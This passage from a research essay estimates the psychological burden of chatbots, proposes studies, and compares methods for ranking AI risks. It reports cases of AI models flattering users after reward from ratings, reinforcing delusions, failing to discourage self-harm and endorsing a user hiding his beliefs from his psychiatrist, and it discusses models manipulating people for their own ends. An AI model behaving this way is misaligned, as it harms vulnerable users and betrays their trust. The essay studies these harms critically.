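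However, WELLBYs make the problem of small effects worse. If chatbots lowered the life satisfaction of a billion users by 0.01 points for a year, the loss would be 10 million WELLBYs. That is more than twenty times the loss from a thousand deaths, which comes to 469,000 WELLBYs if each person loses 67 years at a satisfaction of 7 out of 10 and being dead counts as zero. The change in satisfaction would also be almost impossible to verify. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial would need over 600,000 people in each group to detect it, and a slight change in the wording of the question could easily produce a difference as large.

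Life satisfaction is also a poor guide when people like a product that harms them. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations with the most potential to distort their judgement. If a flattering chatbot makes people feel better about bad decisions, their WELLBYs may rise until they suffer the consequences.

Capability measures are based on the ideas of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that what matters is what people are able to do and be. ICECAP-A, a short British questionnaire for adults, measures how far people can have stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment in their lives, on a scale from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). People fear that chatbots will reduce attachment and autonomy, and DALYs leave out both losses. The questionnaire could also record gains, for example when a disabled person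 uses a chatbot to write letters without a carer's help.

Capability scores still rely on what people say about themselves. Users who don't realise that they have lost a skill will report being as independent as ever, so researchers would also need to test what they can do unaided. There is also little to compare a capability score with, because global estimates for alcohol and bullying come in DALYs. It makes sense to report WELLBYs and capability scores next to DALYs rather than combine them into one total. A combined total would count some losses twice, because a case of depression adds to the DALYs lost and also lowers life satisfaction and capability scores. In the New Zealand costing, Browne and colleagues avoided this by counting only 29.3% of gamblers' lost quality of life as emotional harm, since they had costed debt, relationship problems and lost work separately.

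### Studies that would help

A company can estimate a feature's psychological effects by releasing it in different cities in random order. Suppose it wants to give its chatbot a long-term memory, which may deepen attachment. It could spread the release over a year and survey people's symptoms, friendships and life satisfaction in all the cities throughout. If the average symptom score rose by 0.3 points in cities with the feature and by 0.2 in cities without it, the feature's effect would be about 0.1 points. Comparing the two groups accounts for other changes over the period, such as the season or the news.

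Releasing by city also captures effects on people who don't use the chatbot, such as friends who see less of those who do. The price is a larger sample, because people in the same city tend to resemble one another. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of people surveyed per city and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between cities. With 1,000 people per city and a *ρ* of just 0.001, the sample has to double. The design can't show effects that take longer to appear than the last city has to wait, and it measures one feature and not chatbots as a whole.

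Researchers need health records to study severe harms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes that clinicians file brief reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their conversations. With consent, researchers would link these to records of hospital admissions, medication changes, self-harm and detention under mental health law. The data are extremely sensitive, so the proposal includes removing names, limiting access and keeping the records in a secure research environment. Patients who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse, and linked records will miss people who never seek treatment, including most of those with mild harm.

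The same paper suggests short supervised experiments that compare, for example, a more and a less flattering chatbot. After each conversation, participants would report how certain they were of their beliefs, whether they would consider evidence against those beliefs and how strongly they wanted to keep talking. Researchers would also record how participants slept that night. A few hundred people may be enough to detect changes in these measures. The changes are worth measuring only if longer studies show that they predict harm, since they are not injuries themselves.

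Detecting slow harms requires studies that last for years and begin before people start using chatbots. Researchers could enrol children and adults who don't yet use chatbots, and test their mood, friendships and unaided skills every six months. Comparing each person's later results with their earlier ones would account for stable differences between people who take up chatbots and people who don't. Researchers would also have to ask about life events, since a divorce, for example, could lead someone both to download a companion app and to become depressed.

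Researchers who find no effect should report how much harm their study could have missed, whatever its design. If a trial with 500 people in each group finds no difference in average symptoms, chatbot users could still be up to 0.12 standard deviations worse off within the 95% confidence interval. If symptoms are normally distributed, a shift of that size would raise the share with depression from 5.0% to 6.4%, or 14 million extra cases among a billion users.

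## What a present-day count leaves out: growth and scale

Every burden estimate so far covers a single year. A safety team that begins work now will get its results in later years, when more people may be using chatbots and the chatbots will be different. A projection has to follow four quantities:

burden = users × intensity of use × harm per unit of use × severity

Suppose a billion people each spend 100 hours a year with a chatbot, every million hours cause one extra case of illness, and each case adds 0.1 DALYs. That would mean 100,000 extra cases and 10,000 DALYs a year.

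Each quantity can change while the others stay the same. A launch in a new country adds users, and a memory feature may lengthen conversations. Retraining can change how often the chatbot endorses a delusion, and quicker treatment makes each case less severe. The burden can therefore rise even if chatbots get safer every year.

Suppose exposure (users × intensity) doubles every year while harm per unit of use falls by 30%. The burden then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 a year. To catch up with an established risk whose burden is fixed and 20 times as large, it needs

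ln 20 / ln 1.4 ≈ 8.9 years.

Exposure can't realistically keep doubling for that long, because nine doublings would multiply it by 512. If a billion users became eight billion, roughly everyone alive, the remaining factor of 64 would have to come from heavier use per person, so someone who now spends 15 minutes a day with a chatbot would have to spend 16 hours. The table shows the burden if exposure instead levels off at five times today's level, with today's burden set to 1.

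| Years from now | Exposure keeps doubling | Exposure stops at five times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 20.7 | 0.2 |

The two projections are identical for the first two years but differ a hundredfold after nine. With saturation, the burden never rises much above twice its current level, but only because harm per unit of use keeps falling. If safety work stalled in the third year, the burden would stay at 1.7 times its current level.

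ChatGPT's user growth already seems to be slowing. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* gives 500 million active users in April 2025. That number rose 60% to 800 million by early October, then about 13% to more than 900 million in February 2026. The time each user spends has more room to grow than the number of users.

More intense use may also raise the harm per message, which the formula treats as a separate quantity. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models the conversation histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate to 41.1%. If this pattern holds in ordinary use, doubling the length of conversations would more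 than double the harm.

### One update reaches every user

One company can replace the model behind hundreds of millions of conversations overnight, so the harm from a chatbot can change much faster than the harm from a bottle of whisky, which changes little from year to year.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

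OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

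The checks before launch had a similar weakness, because no launch test measured sycophancy. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Nobody has established how much harm those few days did, but a hypothetical example shows why the quick reversal mattered. At the world's average suicide rate, about 45,000 of 500 million people would die by suicide in a year. An update that raised the rate by 10% would cause about 12 extra deaths a day, or roughly 50 in four days and 4,500 in a year. OpenAI noticed the actual flaw, flattery, quickly because it is visible in a single reply. A flaw that appeared only after weeks of conversation, or only with suicidal users, could last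 much longer.

When many people depend on one model, their risks are correlated, meaning that they tend to be harmed together or not at all. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 chatbots with 500,000 users each, every chatbot has a 1% chance each year of a bad update that harms one in 1,000 of its users. About ten chatbots go wrong in a typical year, and together they harm about 5,000 people. If all 500 million people used one chatbot with the same 1% chance, the long-run average would still be 5,000 a year, but nobody would be harmed in 99 years out of 100, and 500,000 people would be harmed in the other year. A count taken in an ordinary year would find no victims, so the single chatbot would look safe.

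An update can also make a chatbot safer quickly. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations with people in distress.

Outside tests found that GPT-5's behaviour reversed at about the same time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of simulated conversations with the model, run through OpenAI's developer interface (API). In August 2025, harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was about ten times as common as protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In early October, protective behaviour was far more common, although the model's name had not changed. The October update is a likely explanation,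 but the comparison can't confirm it.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection programmers use, as on the ChatGPT website. It suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper, so they may be testing a version of the chatbot that few people use.

Hospital records can't yet show whether the number of patients follows these changes. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases of worsened psychosis came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and they noted the model's documented sycophancy. But the months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so 16 of the cases would have come after it even at a steady rate. More people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about them. The researchers caution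 that their study design cannot establish causation.

### Newer models and delusional beliefs

Projecting future harm requires knowing how harm per unit of use is changing. Several studies published in 2026 give some indication, but they measure how models reply to people with delusions, which is only a proxy for harm.

A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* used 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 similar statements without psychotic content. The researchers gave them to three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, according to the study's data page, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported that the psychotic statements had 43 times higher odds than the others of getting a less appropriate reply from the free version, and nine times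 higher odds with GPT-5. The Washington Times (2026) reported 14 times higher odds for GPT-4o.

Odds ratios are easy to misread. If a version gave flawed replies to 10% of the ordinary statements (an invented figure), its odds of a flawed reply would be 1 to 9. An odds ratio of nine would then mean flawed replies to 50% of the psychotic statements, and an odds ratio of 43 would mean about 83%.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told The Washington Times that the drop from 14 to nine between GPT-4o and GPT-5 wasn't statistically meaningful, and that only the gap between GPT-5 and the free version was. That gap matters because, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so to use the free version.

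The results were out of date when they appeared. OpenAI updated its default model five weeks after the tests, and the journal published the study nearly seven months after them. The researchers wrote that chatbots change too quickly for a peer-reviewed paper to assess ChatGPT's current state.

Models differ more in longer conversations. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, wrote a conversation in which a fictional user, Lee, becomes convinced that he lives in a computer simulation. They gave five models none, part or all of its 116 turns, followed by messages from Lee, such as one about his plan to stop psychiatric medication. Raters who did not know which model had replied scored each response from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as validating the delusion, and on safe behaviour, such as challenging it.

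| Model | Released | Risk score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Release date was a poor guide to safety. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart, but Grok had the highest risk score and Claude the second-lowest. Conversation history also affected the models differently. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 responded more safely with more history. Nicholls and colleagues call the reinforcement of delusions a "preventable alignment failure", since two companies had largely prevented it in this test. The test used one invented user and, for nearly every message, one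 reply per model, so the broad split between models is more reliable than the exact scores.

Recognising a crisis doesn't guarantee a useful response to it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user gradually developing psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the situation in clinical terms by day 3, and four models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently used clinical terms from day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

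Progress across OpenAI's models has also been uneven. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, delusional behaviour appeared in 32.3% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, around 50% from its successor GPT-4o and 15.6% from the much later GPT-5.4. Those percentages overstate what ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong. Still, the rate rose by more than half and then fell by more than two-thirds, so a projection that assumed a steady 30% annual fall would have missed both changes. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models, which none of these studies tested.

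### Harm that appears late

If a harm takes *D* years to appear, this year's cases come from the exposure of *D* years ago. When exposure grows by a factor of *g* a year, today's exposure will eventually cause

*g*^*D* times as many cases as doctors now see.

If a harm takes five years to appear and exposure doubles every year, then five years from now there will be 2⁵ = 32 times as many cases a year as there are today. Withdrawing every chatbot tomorrow would not prevent those cases, because the exposure would already have happened, and the yearly count would keep rising for five years. ChatGPT is only four years old, so any effect it had that took five years to appear would not yet have produced a single case.

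Delayed harm matters most for children. A 12-year-old who takes every quarrel with a friend to a chatbot might get less practice at making up, and the effect might not show until she has a partner or colleagues. There is no direct evidence of this effect, and there could hardly be any yet. Companies are nevertheless making products for this age group. Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such tests examine what the chatbot does now, so they can't show how it will have affected its users by the time they are 25.

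By the time a slow harm becomes visible, its cause may be hard to remove. GPT-4o is an early example of this lock-in. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder, and the company brought GPT-4o back, according to press reports that Kirgis and colleagues cite. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026. Users first resisted losing the model after less than two years on the market, and people who grow up with a particular companion may resist much harder.

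Business models also become harder to change. If a company earns more from longer conversations, a safer design that shortens them costs it money, and that cost rises as the company grows. Schools that reorganise their teaching around chatbots would have to reorganise it again if the chatbots changed.

Some late harms can be reversed. An adult who has stopped writing her own letters can probably pick up the skill again, but nothing can undo a suicide. Lost childhood experience falls somewhere between the two, and researchers don't know where.

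### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Irreversible harm is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but precautions have costs as well. Suppose a government could suspend companion features for children for a year while a study settles whether they are harmful. If they are, the suspension prevents a loss of 50,000 DALYs. Either way, it costs 10,000 DALYs, because some children lose a source of support. With *p* as the probability that the features are harmful, suspending them is better on average if

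*p* × 50,000 > 10,000,

that is, if *p* is above 20%.

The threshold is lower if waiting could lock the features in. Suppose waiting a year brings a 10% chance that they become too entrenched to restrict for the following ten years. If they are harmful, each of those years brings a net loss of 40,000 DALYs, so waiting adds an expected loss of *p* × 0.1 × 10 × 40,000 = *p* × 40,000 DALYs. The threshold falls to 10,000 / 90,000, or about 11%.

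Laws can become entrenched too. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the suspension stays in force for another ten years even if the study clears the features. That adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 10,000 to acting, which raises the threshold to 33%. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of harm should therefore support a suspension that expires automatically but oppose one with a 10% chance of lasting the extra ten years.

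Another argument for waiting is that little is known about cause and effect. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it plausible that existing psychiatric problems lead to heavy chatbot use, which then makes those problems worse. If the association arises mostly because psychiatric problems lead to heavy use, restricting chatbots would help less than the case reports suggest. A rule may also take effect after the behaviour it targets has disappeared, and the *JAMA Psychiatry* results were nearly outdated in the same way.

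Remedies can also go wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the simulated user to stop talking to it on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues describe as premature. A real user might have taken the advice or switched to one of the models that never detected a problem.

Public pressure may be one reason chatbots get safer. Kirgis and colleagues note that the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 followed major lawsuits and a period of intense public criticism. Supporters of waiting can point out that OpenAI improved ChatGPT substantially in October 2025, before US states passed the 16 chatbot laws of 2026, but the company might have done less if everyone had waited for proof.

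Waiting for more evidence is also useful only if somebody collects it. Olisaeloka and colleagues argue that companies should have safety duties throughout a product's life, including testing it before release, monitoring it afterwards and reporting adverse events. Because these duties would leave adults free to use chatbots and would produce the missing evidence, the argument for waiting hardly applies to them.

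### A catastrophe that has not happened

Some AI risks have no cases to count. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people in the next five years. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000,000 / 5 = 2,000 deaths a year.

If each person loses 67 years of life, as in the trial calculation for chatbots, that comes to 134,000 DALYs a year, which would look almost equal to the trial total of 141,000. But the catastrophe's burden scales with the 1% figure. It would be 13,400 DALYs at 0.1% and 1.34 million at 10%.

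Experience is almost useless for choosing between such figures. The probability of five years without an attack is 99% if the risk is 1% and 99.9% if it is 0.1%, so five such years should hardly change anyone's mind. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 five-year periods without an attack, or 1,500 years, during which the risk would have to stay the same.

Ranking risks by historical burden gives the attack a weight of zero, whatever its probability, because it has not killed anyone yet. Burden-of-disease researchers set out to measure health already lost, so it is a mistake to use their table as a forecast. A table for 2018 would have shown no burden from COVID-19, which killed millions of people over the next few years.

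The average also doesn't show that, in the example, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that a million people do. A million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that 2,000 deaths a year would not, so the expected number of deaths may understate the damage.

One objection to comparing risks by expected losses is that anyone can make a risk look worse by imagining a larger disaster. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, four times as many as the attack, but nobody can check the one-in-a-million estimate. Refusing to assign a probability doesn't solve the problem, because spending nothing on a danger amounts to treating its probability as zero, or close to it.

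Dividing the probability into steps that people can study is more useful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model gives real help with an attack, a 20% chance that a capable group then tries one, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds on this scale. Multiplying these gives 1%. Researchers can test the first step directly, and security services have some evidence about the second. But errors multiply too. If all three figures are double what they should be, the true probability is 0.125%, and if all three are half what they should be, it is 8%. A planner should consider the whole range, not only the 2,000 deaths in the middle.

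### Whether chatbot harms warn of larger failures

A small accident can matter because of what it reveals about worse ones, as Three Mile Island did. The GPT-4o episode might similarly reveal something about a larger danger, that AI systems could influence many people against their interests before their developers notice.

Some features of the episode support this reading. OpenAI unintentionally produced a sycophantic model by rewarding answers that users liked. Its tests missed the problem, and it gave the good results more weight than its own experts' doubts. The same sequence could produce a more capable system with more harmful behavior. Flattery was also unusually easy to spot. Users would have had more trouble noticing a model that gradually made them less willing to consult anyone else.

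GPT-4o did something close to that in the test with Lee. When Lee considered hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist, the model approved and described its conversations with him as "a sanctuary". Encouraging someone to avoid people who could correct his beliefs is more serious than agreeing with them.

Yet sycophancy differs from manipulation because a sycophantic model follows the user. It will encourage one person to leave a job and another to stay, depending on what each already wants. A system that influenced people for its own ends, or its owner's, would push them all in the same direction, whatever they wanted. Some companion apps already do this by making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which puts the same pressure on everyone to stay. But companies may have designed this behavior deliberately, in which case it is better evidence about companies than about AI systems that escape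 their developers' control.

To tell whether a chatbot is sycophantic or is steering its users, researchers could recruit people with opposing views on a subject, such as whether to take out a particular loan, and have them discuss it with the chatbot for several weeks. The two groups should end up further apart if the chatbot is sycophantic, and closer together, at a position that benefits someone else, if it is steering them. Accurate information could also bring the groups together, so researchers would need a subject on which the best choice is known.

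Models' written reasoning is another kind of evidence. Moore and colleagues found that one version of Qwen, a Chinese model, often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. In a conversation about whether AI is sentient, it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but that it was "alive" within the story. Here the model seems to have applied a rule badly. The evidence of a larger problem would be much stronger if a model's reasoning showed that it had recognised a user was ill and encouraged his delusion to keep him talking.

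Fixing the visible harm could make manipulation easier. One worry raised in a discussion of the LessWrong article *AI induced psychosis a shallow investigation* is that a model trained to handle delusional users tactfully, as a therapist might, would learn to model and manipulate people's psychological states. It might then humour a researcher with a bad plan instead of pointing out the flaws. A participant replied that any model trained on human feedback probably already learns to adapt its answers to the person. If so, the extra training adds little danger, because the ability to manipulate is already widespread among models.

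AI companies are in the best position to find out whether the two problems are connected. They could train two copies of a model, one with users' ratings as a reward and one without, and test both on tasks unrelated to mental health, such as advising a customer when the worse product earns the company more. If the copy trained on ratings also gave more self-serving advice, sycophancy would be a symptom of a broader problem. If both copies gave equally honest advice, the case for treating chatbot harms as an early warning would be weaker, although the harms would be just as serious.

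## From comparison to safety priorities

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to divide its budget among dangers as different as pesticides, leaking fuel tanks and a warming climate. Congress had passed separate laws for many of them, and the agency had never compared them. In 1986 its head asked some 75 senior managers and technical experts to try. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), compared 31 problems on four kinds of risk: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and losses of welfare, such as harm to crops and buildings.

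EPA's experts put global warming and indoor air pollution among the higher risks and hazardous waste sites among the lower ones. The public's ranking was close to the reverse, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The public's ranking came from an opinion poll, so the two lists aren't strictly comparable. Spending followed the public's ranking. EPA expected the annual cost of Superfund, which cleans up abandoned waste sites, to rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion in 2000.

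### Why EPA could not simply follow the ranking

The experts had judged residual risk, the danger that remains after existing controls, so a low rank didn't mean that EPA was wasting its money. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, a newsletter that covered the report, repeated its warning that some problems may be small because the agency attends to them. Suppose a programme cuts a yearly loss of 1,000 DALYs to 100. A ranking by residual risk would put the problem near the bottom, but closing the programme would bring back the other 900. Similarly, if few people have managed to misuse an AI model to make a weapon, part of the reason may be that companies employ staff to prevent it.

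The experts also left out the cost and availability of controls, the benefits of the polluting activities, and EPA's legal powers. One of the technical volumes, *Comparative Risk Project Report of the Cancer Work Group*, cautions against treating its ranking as a list of priorities for regulation. In 1989 a new head of the agency asked its Science Advisory Board to review the work. The first of the ten recommendations in the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which can mean passing over the greatest risk if nobody knows how to reduce it.

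Konisky (2001) writes in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* that the exercise didn't immediately lead EPA to reallocate its resources. The law left the agency little room to do so. GAO explains that EPA's duties came from a dozen or so statutes with different standards of risk. Without formal approval from Congress, the agency could shift no more than $1 million between programmes funded from the same appropriation. EPA did start to analyse how much risk reduction each budget change would gain or lose. By 2001, all ten of its regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had also completed their own rankings.

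No two of them used exactly the same list of problems, and how a list divides problems affects the result. EPA listed outdoor air pollution as three problems, while Vermont listed it as one. The trial burden calculation for chatbots has the same weakness. It came to about 141,000 DALYs, including 67,000 from deaths and 72,500 from mild depression. Against another risk of 100,000 DALYs, chatbots would rank first as a single entry, but second and third if deaths and depression were listed separately.

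### What 272 experts said about AI risks

The nearest equivalent for AI is a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to assess 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw a summary of one another's anonymous answers and could then revise their own.

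For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Ten kinds of harm define the levels, and the table shows two of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | More serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
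| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The mean severity is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. These five risks had the highest means in the scenario where governments and companies add no new safeguards.

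| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The first and fifth means are only 0.05 apart, so the order within the top five tells us very little.

Most of the harms from talking to chatbots belong under "overreliance and unsafe use". This category covers emotional dependence, misplaced trust and weakened social ties, as well as unsafe reliance on AI in situations such as a medical emergency. The category ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be especially salient, or that experts may care about something the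 severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale makes the second reading plausible. Its ten kinds of harm are physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to rights, democracy and privacy. None of these is psychological, so an expert who expected a million people to become lonelier or more depressed had no obvious place to record it.

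The severity scale does include deaths, but its bands are very wide. The trial calculation assumed 1,000 deaths a year from chatbots, or 5,000 over five years, which counts as severe, but 500,000 deaths would fall in the same band. Averaging the severity scores hides even larger differences. If an expert is certain that a risk will kill between 1 and 99 people, its mean severity is 3. If she thinks another risk is equally likely to do negligible harm or to kill more than a million people, its mean is also (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, although the expected number of deaths is at least 5,000 times higher.

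The two questions also had different respondents. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 111 claimed expertise in overreliance, but everyone could pick any risk as a top concern. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of those 111 specialists and 25% of the other 161 experts picked overreliance. It would then be a top concern for about 17% of the panel, even though few specialists chose it. The real percentages can be checked in the study's public data. If specialists picked overreliance as often as everyone else did, its salience to people outside the field couldn't explain the gap.

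The probabilities need as much caution as the ranks. Even with pragmatic safeguards, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. To kill more than a million people in five years, overreliance would have to cause an average of over 200,000 deaths a year, more than a quarter of the number of suicides worldwide. The experts may have been thinking of financial losses or some other route to catastrophe, but the averages don't show which. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

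### Rankings built from incidents

Counting reported incidents requires no forecasts. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used MIT researchers' AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026. Malicious actors accounted for 567 of them. Human–computer interaction, the domain that includes overreliance, accounted for 42, or under 3%.

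That share is a poor guide to how common the harm is. By November 2025, The New York Times alone had found a similar number of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The tracker assigns each incident to only one domain, so some chatbot cases may be in another, such as AI safety failures. It also rates severity on the same ten kinds of harm as the Delphi study, none of which is psychological damage.

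Two rankings from this tracker can be almost exact opposites if they use different indexes. The table shows six of the ten kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Rank by lean towards severe ratings | Rank by concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 2 | 9 |
| Privacy | 3 | 8 |
| Physical | 7 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 9 | 2 |
| Environmental | 10 | 1 |

The first index, AIH, rises when more incidents are rated highly severe. The table uses its values for direct harm. The second is a version of the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. It measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels, regardless of whether they cluster at high or low severity.

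This explains why environmental harm ranks first on the second index. The tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. With three ratings and five levels, the second index is 0.462 when every incident is at the same level. Environmental harm scores 0.461, so nearly all incidents have the same environmental rating, and the first index shows that this rating is low. Environmental harm ranks first because hardly any of these incidents harmed the environment much.

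Giudici and colleagues suggest that a high score may mark a category for closer examination, but say it doesn't by itself indicate greater severity or more victims. The harm with the highest score is the one that the recorded incidents caused least, so a funder who overlooked that caveat would start with it.

The ranking of harms also depends on the database. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) applied AIH to incidents from a different public collection in *AI Harmonics* and found that political and physical harms deserved the most urgent attention. In the MIT tracker, direct harm to democracy ranks sixth and direct physical harm seventh on the same index. The two collections define their categories differently, so neither result refutes the other, but a company could defend quite different priorities depending on which collection it chose.

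### Whether to correct public concern

GAO treated the influence of public opinion on EPA's budget mainly as a problem, and recommended that the agency educate people about relative risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the general case for this view in *Misfearing* (2006), where he argues that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. He blames bounded rationality, the limits on attention and information that make people rely on mental shortcuts. Because these mistakes cause serious problems for governments as well as individuals, he proposed in *Laws of Fear* giving authority to experts who are insulated from politics and who compare costs with benefits.

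In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues dispute Sunstein's explanation. They argue that people form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural worldview, their picture of how society should be. They think this better explains why individuals differ, why experts disagree, and why political conflict over risk is so intense. Sunstein replies that this "cultural cognition" is itself a product of bounded rationality, because people largely adopt the fears of those around them.

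Neither side's explanation of why people are afraid settles what a regulator should do. A fear that people pick up from their neighbours may still express a value worth respecting, since people pick up most of their values that way. It may also rest on a false belief about how many people a product has hurt, even if it does express a value.

The policy disagreement is over what cost–benefit analysis leaves out. Sunstein sees cost–benefit analysis as protection against factual error. Kahan and colleagues object that it also cuts the law off from people's ideas of a good society. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that anyone genuinely committed to democracy can't simply dismiss popular views of risk as products of bounded rationality.

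According to the prevailing account, ordinary people judging a risk care whether it is voluntary, whether the authorities have earned their trust, and what will happen to future generations. Margolis summarises this account in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* in order to challenge it. If it is right, concern about chatbots could reflect values such as consent, fairness and control. A 12-year-old can't consent to using a companion app in the way an adult can. Fairness matters if a company earns money from long conversations while users and their families bear the damage. Control matters because users can close the app but have no say in how the next update will behave. A DALY total doesn't account for whether the victims consented, profited or had any control.

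One way to take both arguments seriously is to treat the number of victims and the importance of each kind of harm as separate questions. A regulator would answer the first from the best evidence, however worried people are, and ask the public about the second. Suppose the burden is 1,000 DALYs, of which 300 fall on children, and a representative panel decides that harm to children should count double. The weighted total is

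700 + 2 × 300 = 1,300.

Everyone can see an explicit weight and argue about it, which they can't do when an expert adjusts a ranking by instinct. Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, also expects public participation to improve the technical analysis and make people more willing to accept the decision.

This solution depends on separating the two questions, which may not be possible. If values shape which figures people believe, a panel that dislikes AI companies may reject a low estimate of harm before it considers the weights. The public also has no single worldview, so somebody has to decide whose weights count. Kahan and colleagues admit that it is difficult to design procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews. They also concede that the best defence of Sunstein's proposal may be that technical analysis avoids a divisive fight over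 whose vision of society the law should endorse.

Experts would still have to make value judgements if they set the weights. The EPA's Science Advisory Board accepted that subjective values should influence a ranking of risks. Toxicology can't determine, for example, whether a danger to infants is worse than an equal danger to the elderly.

### What the next engineer can achieve

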